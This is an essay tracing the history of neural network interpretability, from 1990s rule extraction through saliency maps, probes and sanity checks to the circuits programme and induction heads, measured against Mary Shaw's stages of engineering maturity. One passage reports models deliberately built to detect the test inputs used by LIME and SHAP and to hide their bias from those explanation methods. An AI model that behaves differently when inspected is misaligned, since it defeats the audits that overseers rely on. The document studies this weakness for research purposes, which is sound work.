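# The history of neural network interpretability, and whether genomics or software engineering shows how it could mature

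## What interpretability studies, and what it would mean for it to mature

Interpretability is the part of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, either from what happens inside it or from how its outputs depend on its inputs. A neural network is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than, like an ordinary program, from instructions that somebody wrote. Developers design the training but not the network that results, and in almost all cases they do not understand that network, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

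Interpretability began as scattered rules of thumb and now has laboratories, companies and shared tools. Researchers in its best-known branch, which Chris Olah named mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. They often describe where their work is heading by comparing it to an older field. Some choose genomics, where biologists learned to read DNA and later to edit it. Others choose software engineering, where programmers decompile a program (recover readable code from the version the machine runs), debug it and patch it. Both groups assume that interpretability is immature and could mature in a recognisable way, which is hard to judge without knowing what the field studies and what maturity would mean.

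### A network with twelve weights

Two switches, one downstairs and one upstairs, control a staircase light that is on when exactly one switch is up. A very small neural network can compute this rule. Its inputs are x for the downstairs switch and y for the upstairs one, each 1 for up and 0 for down. Three neurons sit between the inputs and the output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and a constant, and turns any negative total into zero.

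- A = max(0, x + y)
- B = max(0, x + y − 1)
- C = max(0, 2x + 2y − 3)
- light = A − 2B + 0·C

The weights are the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next. Counting the constants, there are twelve: 1, 1 and 0 for neuron A; 1, 1 and −1 for B; 2, 2 and −3 for C; and 1, −2 and 0 for the output. In a real network, training sets the weights through many small corrections, and they are never such round numbers. Activations are the numbers the neurons produce for a particular input, so they change with the input, as the table shows. Its last two columns, used later, give the output when B or C is forced to zero.

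| x | y | A | B | C | Light | Light without B | Light without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who has the twelve weights and this table has complete access to the network, but still has to work out the rule that the light comes on when exactly one switch is up. That takes a minute here because the table has only four rows. With forty switches, it would have about a trillion. A large language model has billions of weights and accepts any text as input, so nobody will ever write out its table.

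Even small networks can puzzle the people who trained them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding the numbers and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they could inspect every weight from the start.

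Description length is one way to express the difference between access and explanation. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and likens it to description length. According to the paper, interpretability depends mainly on the model's form and much less on the particular values of its weights. That seems right about how easy a model is to describe, but the content of the description also depends on those values. Changing the −2 in the staircase network to −1 leaves the form the same but makes the sentence about exactly one switch false.

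A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, neuron B represents the feature "both switches are up" because its activation is 1 when they are and 0 otherwise. "Exactly one switch is up" is also a feature, but no single neuron represents it. It appears only in a weighted sum, neuron A's activation minus twice neuron B's. Researchers call the proportions in such a sum a direction in the activations. They often look for features as directions because single neurons in real networks tend to be hard to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

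Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature. Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. "Both switches are up" seems doubtful as a feature under that definition, because it combines two simpler facts. They also discuss looser definitions, such as any measurable property of a phenomenon, or input patterns that people find meaningful and can put into words. They see the difficulty of pinning down the term as a sign that the field is still pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it lacks the shared basic concepts of a settled science.

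### Reading, writing and causal tests

Reading a network means finding out what it represents or computes, and writing to it means changing its behaviour by acting on chosen internal parts. The goals that Sharkey and colleagues set for the field include reading tasks, such as monitoring an AI system for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how it will act in untested situations, and writing tasks, such as adapting its internal mechanisms or editing its weights. Their definition of understanding also covers both: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Since either ability is enough, a researcher who can use such knowledge to fix one specific fault meets the definition without having a full account of the network.

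In reverse engineering, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does and then test the hypothesis. Concept-based interpretability works in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and searching for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Researchers often search with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some property from a network's activations.

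Suppose somebody probes the staircase network for "both switches are up". Neurons B and C each predict it correctly in all four rows. Their weights differ, but their activations are always identical, so correlation can't distinguish them. A causal test can do so by forcing one neuron to zero, leaving everything else alone and running the inputs again. Without B, the output for two raised switches rises from 0 to 2, turning the light on when it should be off. Without C, the output stays the same in every row because it takes C's activation with a weight of zero, so the network doesn't use the information present in C.

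In a network this small, the zero is easy to see. In a large one, a neuron's activation feeds many later neurons whose effects can add up or cancel, so inspection seldom shows whether the activation affects the output. One of the field's open problems that Sharkey and colleagues list is that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

Removal has its own weaknesses. Without A, the staircase network gives the wrong output in three rows out of four, which shows that A matters but gives little indication that A counts raised switches. The test is also somewhat artificial, because forcing A to zero while B stays at 1 puts the network in a state that no setting of the switches produces. The network then outputs −2, which it would never otherwise do.

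Writing takes two main forms, steering and model editing. Suppose the owner of the staircase now wants the light on whenever at least one switch is up. Steering changes activations at run time, so holding B at zero keeps the light on when both switches are up. Model editing permanently changes selected weights. Changing the weight on B in the output from −2 to −1 makes the four outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, as the owner wanted. Raising the weight on A in the output from 1 to 1.5 would also bring the both-up output to 1, but it would have the side effect of raising the two single-switch outputs from 1 to 1.5. If the owner trusted the probe and changed neuron C's incoming weights instead, the light would not change. The editor can check every consequence of an edit to this network because it has only four possible inputs, but can test only a sample of a language model's inputs.

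### Mary Shaw on how a craft becomes engineering

Mary Shaw, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the account of maturity that best fits these questions. In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, Shaw (1990) examined older engineering fields to work out what software engineering might become. She concluded that it was not yet a true engineering discipline but had the potential to be one.

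*Software's Chronic Crisis* (Gibbs, 1994) describes the three stages of Shaw's progression. In the craft stage, virtuosos and talented amateurs work by intuition and brute force, progress is haphazard, and knowledge spreads slowly and casually. In the commercial stage, skilled craftsmen follow established procedures, refine them through experience, pay attention to cost, and make things to sell. In the professional engineering stage, educated practitioners rely on theory, and analysis makes new applications possible.

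McConnell (2001), in *Art, Science, and Engineering*, explains what moves a field from commerce to engineering on this account. Commercial production runs into problems that trial and error cannot solve. If enough money is at stake, a science develops around those problems, and engineering proper begins when its theories start to improve practice. But Shaw notes in a later set of slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, that science often arises from people codifying what practitioners already do.

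Bridges are Shaw's main example. Roman builders advanced through failure and repair, without using mathematics to decide a bridge's size or shape. Later builders had rules of thumb about proportions. Good theories of statics and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700, tables of material properties by about 1750, and formal analysis of a whole bridge by about 1850. According to the slides, the hardest problem was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force.

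Chemical engineering took less time to mature. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025), which includes a history of the profession's ambitions, reports that Shaw dated chemical engineering's commercial stage to the Leblanc process for making alkali, around 1790. The engineering stage came between 1890 and 1915 with "unit operations", which are standard steps, such as distillation and filtration, that recur across plants making different products.

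The stages are only a rough guide. Misa calls models of this kind stylised, and the boundaries between stages vary from source to source. In Misa's summary of the 1990 article, Roman engineering has already reached the commercial stage, while Shaw's slides list Roman bridges under craft. The scheme also doesn't imply that every field will reach the final stage. InfoQ's *Software* (2015), a report of a talk Shaw gave twenty-five years after the article, says she judged that software still had not reached it.

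### Five marks of maturity

Shaw wrote about fields that build things, but interpretability examines things that training has built, so her account needs some adapting before it can serve as a test. The adapted working test has five signs of maturity: agreed units, ground truth for checking claims, theory that predicts new cases, tools that work for people who did not invent them, and edits with known side effects. This list is not Shaw's own, and some of the signs are closer to her account than others.

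Agreed units are the parts that everyone in a field uses to describe its objects. Engineers used forces to describe bridges and unit operations to describe chemical plants. Without agreed units, two researchers can study the same network, report different parts, and be unable to tell whether they disagree.

Ground truth is an independently known answer that an explanation can be checked against. Shaw hardly needed to mention it, because a bad bridge falls down. A wrong explanation of a neuron has no such obvious consequence. The claim that C signals that both switches are up sounds as good as the same claim about B. Software research has had this problem too. Gibbs quotes Victor Basili of the University of Maryland describing colleagues who propose a method and assume that "it is right just because I told you so". For interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues discuss two remedies, benchmarks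 and "model organisms", which are networks that researchers study or build to test their hypotheses.

The criterion that theory should predict new cases comes almost directly from Shaw, who says that in engineering, analysis of a design predicts the properties of the finished thing. Statics, for example, let engineers calculate the properties of a bridge that nobody had yet built, whereas Roman builders could copy one that had stood. The equivalent in interpretability would be a theory that predicts how a network will behave on inputs, or how a new network will turn out, before anyone looks. An explanation that fits only the cases its inventor had already seen would not meet this criterion. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) has a similar requirement, with predictability as one of three scientific standards. The other two, falsifiability and reproducibility, fall mostly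 under ground truth here.

Shaw remarked that engineering enables ordinary people to do what formerly required virtuosos. In practice, that requires tools that work for strangers. She told Gibbs that mature fields put proved solutions into handbooks, so that even novices can handle routine designs and the most talented people can work on the hard ones. Bridge design has gone beyond handbooks, and Shaw's slides describe software that Pennsylvania's transport department requires for simple bridges with spans of 18 to 200 feet, which takes the work from problem statement to finished drawings. An interpretability method would work for strangers if an engineer who had never met its inventors could apply it to an unfamiliar network and get a correct answer.

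The mark "edits with known side effects" is the furthest from Shaw, whose examples concern new structures. It extends her point about prediction from designs to changes, so an engineer should be able to state, before altering a network, what else will change and by how much. An edit can have side effects and still pass. The clumsy edit to the staircase network would, since anyone can work out the size of its side effect beforehand. The mark is included because Shaw ties the word "engineering" to a level of assurance that protects public health, safety and welfare. According to InfoQ, she saw the greatest need for it in fully automated systems that run unattended and whose failure would be catastrophic.

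*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) offers another test, which grades research on two scales. The first measures how concrete the recommended actions are, from a vague suggestion that the findings could inform safety research up to an exact specification. The second measures how well evidence supports those actions, with the top grade reserved for work that shows benefits outside interpretability. These scales measure usefulness, and a field can be useful well before it is mature. Roman builders would have done well on both scales with very little theory, since their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century.

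## Rules of thumb: interpretability before 2020

Interpretability before 2020 fits the craft stage of Shaw's scheme fairly well. Researchers used if-then rules in the 1990s, pictures and heat maps for the image networks of the 2010s, and probes for language models. They passed a method on mainly because its results looked sensible. Until 2018 and 2019, they had no good test for whether a convincing explanation reflected anything the network had learned. Several popular methods failed such tests once they were introduced.

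### If-then rules from small networks

Around 1990 the main rival to neural networks was the expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules from experts. People could read an expert system's reasoning but not a network's, so researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built a network from rough rules about a subject and trained it on examples. They then extracted corrected rules that an expert could read.

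Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* used validity interval analysis, which checks a proposed rule by giving every neuron a range of possible activations and narrowing those ranges layer by layer. If, under the rule's conditions, no value left in the output's range contradicts the rule, then the rule holds for every input it covers. In the staircase network, fixing both switches at 1 forces A to 2, B to 1 and the output to 0, which proves the rule that the light is off when both switches are up.

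By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to classify them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. According to the online guide *Understanding the data*, the methods differ in the kinds of rule they can express, whether they analyse single neurons, and the quality of the rules. Quality includes accuracy, or how often the rules are right about the world, and fidelity, or how closely they match the network. For example, a set of rules can be right about most patients but still be a poor account of how the network classifies them.

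Tickle, Andrews and colleagues pointed out in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most work on rule extraction dealt with feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. Rule extraction largely dropped out of use as networks grew. An image network of 2013 took in about 150,000 numbers per picture, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader.

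Readable rules could still be useful, as a hospital case in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* illustrates. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were the most accurate, but software that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule for sending asthma patients home. The hospital had always put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared to lower the risk of complications. Rich Caruana and colleagues reasoned that the networks had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them.

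### Pictures of what a network responds to

In 2012 a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Nobody could explain why it worked so well. Zeiler and Fergus complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that without an explanation, designing better networks was trial and error.

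In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2013), Zeiler and Fergus ran a network backwards to show which pattern in an image had caused a given activation. They kept that activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and reversed each operation until they reached the pixels. Early layers responded to corners and edges, middle layers to textures such as mesh, and later layers to dog faces and whole objects. The photographs that most strongly activated one group of neurons seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the neurons were responding to grass in the backgrounds.

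Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over each photograph and watched how the output changed. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but covering the wheel affected the answer most. As with neuron C in the staircase network, the most active part of a network isn't always the part that most affects its answer.

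In an early example of interpretability improving network design, the pictures also exposed two flaws in the 2012 winner. Its first-layer filters missed medium-sized patterns, and moving them across the image in large steps caused distortions in later layers. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the step from 4 pixels to 2, which improved classification.

A related technique creates an image by adjusting pixels to maximise a chosen neuron's activation or class score. Nautilus reports that Jason Yosinski's version produced ghostly but recognisable faces as long as a constraint kept the images close to natural photographs. Without the constraint, it produced static that the network labelled with full confidence, so the pictures were readable partly because of the constraint. Cynthia Rudin, who builds rule-based models, told the magazine that interpretations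 in vision were "completely within the eye of the beholder". Despite this criticism, the technique became one step in the circuits programme after 2020.

### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map marks the parts of one input that most affect one output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, derived theirs from a linear model, in which a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a straight-line approximation to the class score S will do:

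S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I = I₀

The gradient w has one entry for each pixel and colour, and each entry says how fast the score changes as that value changes. The map M gives each pixel its largest entry, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over colours k of |w(i, j, k)|

Computing a saliency map takes a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in a contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had trained only on labels for whole images, not on objects' positions.

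The staircase network shows two limits of such maps. With both switches up, the gradient is −1 for each switch, so lowering either one slightly makes the light brighter. With both switches a quarter of the way up, where B is zero, the gradient is +1 for each. The explanation reverses between two inputs to the same network, and a map that ignores signs would not show the reversal.

LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to copies close to the original. In a typical application, *Interpretable Few-Shot Learning via Linear Distillation* (2019) uses LIME to show which parts of a handwritten digit its classifier relied on. The result depends on what counts as close. For the staircase light with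 both switches up, if LIME tries only settings that change at most one switch, the best fit is 2 − x − y, in which each raised switch pushes the light towards off. If it counts all four settings equally, the best fit is a constant 0.5 and neither switch seems to matter.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee in 2017, approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. An input's share is the average change it causes when the inputs join one at a time, over every possible order:

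share of i = average over orders of [output with i and the inputs before it − output with only the inputs before it]

If both switches start down, raising x first adds 1 to the output, and then raising y subtracts 1. In the other order the effects swap, so each switch's effects average to a share of zero. The shares correctly add up to the total change in output, which is also zero, but it would be wrong to take a zero share to mean "irrelevant", because flipping either switch always changes the light.

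LIME and SHAP are still widely used, especially for tables of data such as loan records. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exposed a serious weakness by building biased models whose bias neither method revealed. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, so a model that detects those inputs can produce unbiased outputs for them and biased outputs for real data.

### A word without a definition, and a speech about alchemy

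Some researchers had doubts before anyone had run a decisive test. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and argued that it covered several different ideas. One was transparency, which could mean that a person can work through the whole model, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Another was post-hoc explanation, such as a saliency map, which gives useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model reached it.

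Lipton used these distinctions to argue against the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with thousands of engineered inputs is too big for a person to work through, and its weights can mislead. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. A long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, which is also an argument against rule extraction. Lipton also warned that people who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may produce explanations that are plausible but false. The paper appeared at a workshop that closed with a panel on the meaning of "interpretability", where, according to Nautilus, each panellist gave a different answer.

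How to evaluate explanations was just as unsettled. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) said that researchers were relying on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation. The most demanding kind tests an explanation on the real task, for example by measuring whether doctors make better diagnoses with it. A less demanding kind uses lay people and simpler tasks, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding kind involves no people and scores explanations on a proxy such as brevity, which makes sense only if earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy. In 2020, *Interpretability and Explainability* still described evaluation as "largely an open problem".

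In December 2017 the quarrel spread to machine learning as a whole. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had won a "test of time" award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and Rahimi compared current practice to alchemy in the acceptance speech. Rahimi said that systems that affect healthcare and elections should rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy" (quoted in Synced, 2017).

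Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that insisting on theory could do harm, since it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked.

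Shaw's example of bridges supports LeCun's point that practice can come before theory, because the Romans built them without statics. But in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", with controlled experiments like those physicists run. They also withdrew one of the speech's examples, a supposed instability in training that turned out to be a software bug. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were useful and asked skilled practitioners to share "simple experiments, simple theorems" that newcomers could learn from.

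LeCun's defence works better for networks than for explanations of them. People can tell that an image classifier works before they know why, because they can measure its error rate. Saliency maps have no such score, and if nobody can say what a wrong map would look like, saying that a map works means little more than that people like it.

### What happened when researchers scrambled the weights

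Rahimi mentioned in the reply that Moritz Hardt had once given the same advice as LeCun, which was to fix what you don't like. Within a year, Hardt and Been Kim were co-authors on a paper reporting one of the simple experiments the field had been missing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started from the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map explains what the network has learned, replacing the weights with random numbers should change the map.

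They ran this test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one version they scrambled the weights cumulatively, from the output layer to the input layer, which took 17 steps for Inception. In another they scrambled a single layer at a time and left the rest intact. Each time, they compared the new map with the original.

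| Method | How it makes the map | Result with scrambled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the class score for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's activations, weighted by their average slopes | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each slope by the pixel's value | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages slopes between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Map looked similar, but its signs changed |
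| Guided backpropagation | Takes slopes, but zeroes negative ones on the way back | Map stayed the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Map stayed the same |

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling the network's layers. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity by checking whether two maps ranked the pixels in the same order. The maps continued to agree if signs were ignored, but with signs kept, the agreement fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. A person looking at the usual heat map would have missed the change.

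In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the training labels instead. They trained networks until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right, which was possible only by memorising them. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but for a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that if an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random, it cannot explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

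The failures probably occurred because much of each picture came from the input. Multiplying a slope by a pixel's value gives zero wherever the background is zero, so the shape of a digit survives even if the slopes are random. Convolutional networks also tend to produce maps that emphasise edges, whatever their weights. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, made pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation. People who saw a bird's outline in a map took it as evidence that the network had looked at the bird, but the outline would have been there anyway.

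The test can show that a method is insensitive to the model, but not that its maps are correct, and whether a method fails can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object in these pictures, and both gave different maps for a random network. So the 2018 result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is useless everywhere. It does seem decisive against judging maps by eye, since the method's maps had looked just as convincing where it failed. Scrambling weights has since become a routine check, which *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies to its own maps.

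### Probes and the random-label control

Language researchers mostly used probes, which had a similar problem. In a typical study, a probe predicted each word's part of speech, and researchers took high accuracy as evidence that the language model represented grammar. But a sufficiently powerful probe can learn the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test to distinguish between the two explanations.

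Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No language model has learned these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

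| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 neurons each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes scored almost the same on real tags, but the larger ones did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones, so their high scores are weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, one probe scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random one. Dropout, a popular way to stop probes from memorising, did not reliably help, but cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons did.

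The control could also change which of a model's layers seemed to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

Critics accepted the need for a baseline but objected to control tasks, which give each word a random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argued that because "love" gets the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, the task is unlike real language and favours pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to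 the opposite ranking. Because activations contain the identity of each word, a good score on random tags may reflect what is easy to read from the model as well as what the probe can memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing plain accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described using the activations.

Researchers still use controls of this type on much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched (copied) into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, so position alone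 cannot explain their scores.

### Two communities and four meanings of "mechanistic"

Language and image researchers had little contact in these years, and their separation shaped the field that followed. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the language side back to about 2016. Language researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and had their own track at the main computational linguistics conference by 2020. They studied individual neurons, probes and attention (the weights a model gives to other words as it processes one), and some already tested their findings by intervening on the network.

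Chris Olah came from computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency methods. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from those methods, whose reputation was falling after work such as that of Adebayo and colleagues. When the circuits programme moved to language models in 2021, language researchers had already been interpreting such models for years. Many of the programme's recruits came from outside the field, often because they feared that AI threatened human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and in chat groups, where few language researchers saw their work. Language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring five years of results.

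Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings that "mechanistic" acquired along the way:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its inputs to its outputs through its intermediate activations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a network's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that grew up around Olah's programme.
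- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, especially on language models.

They argue that the last meaning spread partly because the newer community had grants, students and public attention, which gave older researchers a reason to adopt its label. The cultural meanings could produce odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the model-editing paper he credited with the technique. The word "mechanistic" was meant to exclude saliency, which the mechanistic community has since adopted as a tool. Hewitt and Liang's probes are mechanistic in the broad technical and cultural senses but not in the narrow ones, because they read a network's activations without testing causes and came from the older community.

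## From circuits to a research industry, 2020 to 2026

The circuits programme began in 2020 with six authors at OpenAI and one image classifier. By 2026 its researchers could find millions of features in a commercial chatbot and trace some of the steps behind an answer. Investors valued one interpretability company at more than a billion dollars. The researchers had started by studying single neurons, but most neurons in language models had too many meanings, so they switched to features learned by a second network. In 2026 they still had no independent way to check that these features were the right parts to study.

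### Three claims modelled on cell biology

Most earlier interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed examining individual neurons and even individual weights, much as early biologists had examined cells under the microscope. Their model was Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out like Schwann's third, and they made three of their own:

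1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

The first claim is a proposal for the agreed units that a mature field needs. The second is about how to use them, and a circuit that detects cars is an example. In one of the later layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, a single neuron responds to cars. It takes its input from earlier features, with weights that depend on position. Windows near the top of the patch of image that the neuron covers count as evidence of a car, as do wheels near the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier features mean can read a rough description of a car from the weights.

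To the researchers' surprise, the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of using another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish a car from a dog as long as the two don't appear together. But superposition makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which researchers can't examine separately.

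Their most thorough evidence that neurons can have real meanings came from curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. The researchers generated images that maximised each neuron's activation, looked at the photographs that activated it most, and tested it on artificial curves. When they rotated an image, one neuron's activation fell as the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. They then examined the incoming weights, checked which later neurons used the output, and finally set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, which behaved much like the original.

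The first two tests rely on the same kind of visual judgement that had misled people about saliency maps. The handmade detector is much stronger evidence, because someone who had misunderstood the neuron probably couldn't have built a working copy. However, curves are a simple feature from an early layer, and Olah and colleagues admitted that they didn't know what many of the smaller weights were for.

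The researchers had less evidence for the third claim, universality, and called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons probably help find the edge of an object against a blurred background, and the researchers had not thought of them before finding them. If universality holds widely, they wrote, people could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly fails, researchers will have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those stop changing every year.

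### How a language model repeats a phrase

Olah then moved to Anthropic, where the research programme turned to transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, so the research programme drew on both biology and software within its first two years. They began with models of at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. They also left out the layers of ordinary neurons because they had made little progress in understanding them.

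A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them, so each list is a running total, called the residual stream, of what the model has computed about that token so far. Attention heads move information between tokens. In each head, one set of weights determines which earlier tokens it takes information from, and a separate set determines what information it moves.

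With no attention layers, a model can predict the next token only from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". A single attention layer lets it also take account of one earlier token at a time. With two layers, the heads in the second can use what heads in the first have written, and the researchers found a new mechanism, which they named the induction head. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

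1. A head in the first layer copies information about each word into the list of the word after it. The list for "sat" now records that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer searches for an earlier word whose list records "cat" as the previous word. It finds "sat".
3. The second head copies "sat" into the current list, which makes "sat" a more likely next word.

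After "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, then "the" and "mat". For any words A and B, the mechanism applies the rule that if B followed A earlier in the text, it will probably follow A again.

Elhage and colleagues tested the rule on random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help a model predict such a sequence, yet the induction heads still found the right tokens to copy. The weights also had the properties the explanation required, with one part of each head matching identical tokens and another copying them. For these small models, that is about as good as evidence in interpretability gets. The researchers were still careful about what "understanding" meant, writing that a one-layer model held no further algorithmic mystery, but that nobody could keep all of its contents in their head, any more than they could memorise a large database.

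It is harder to establish whether the same mechanism matters in large models. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's error on the 50th and 500th tokens.

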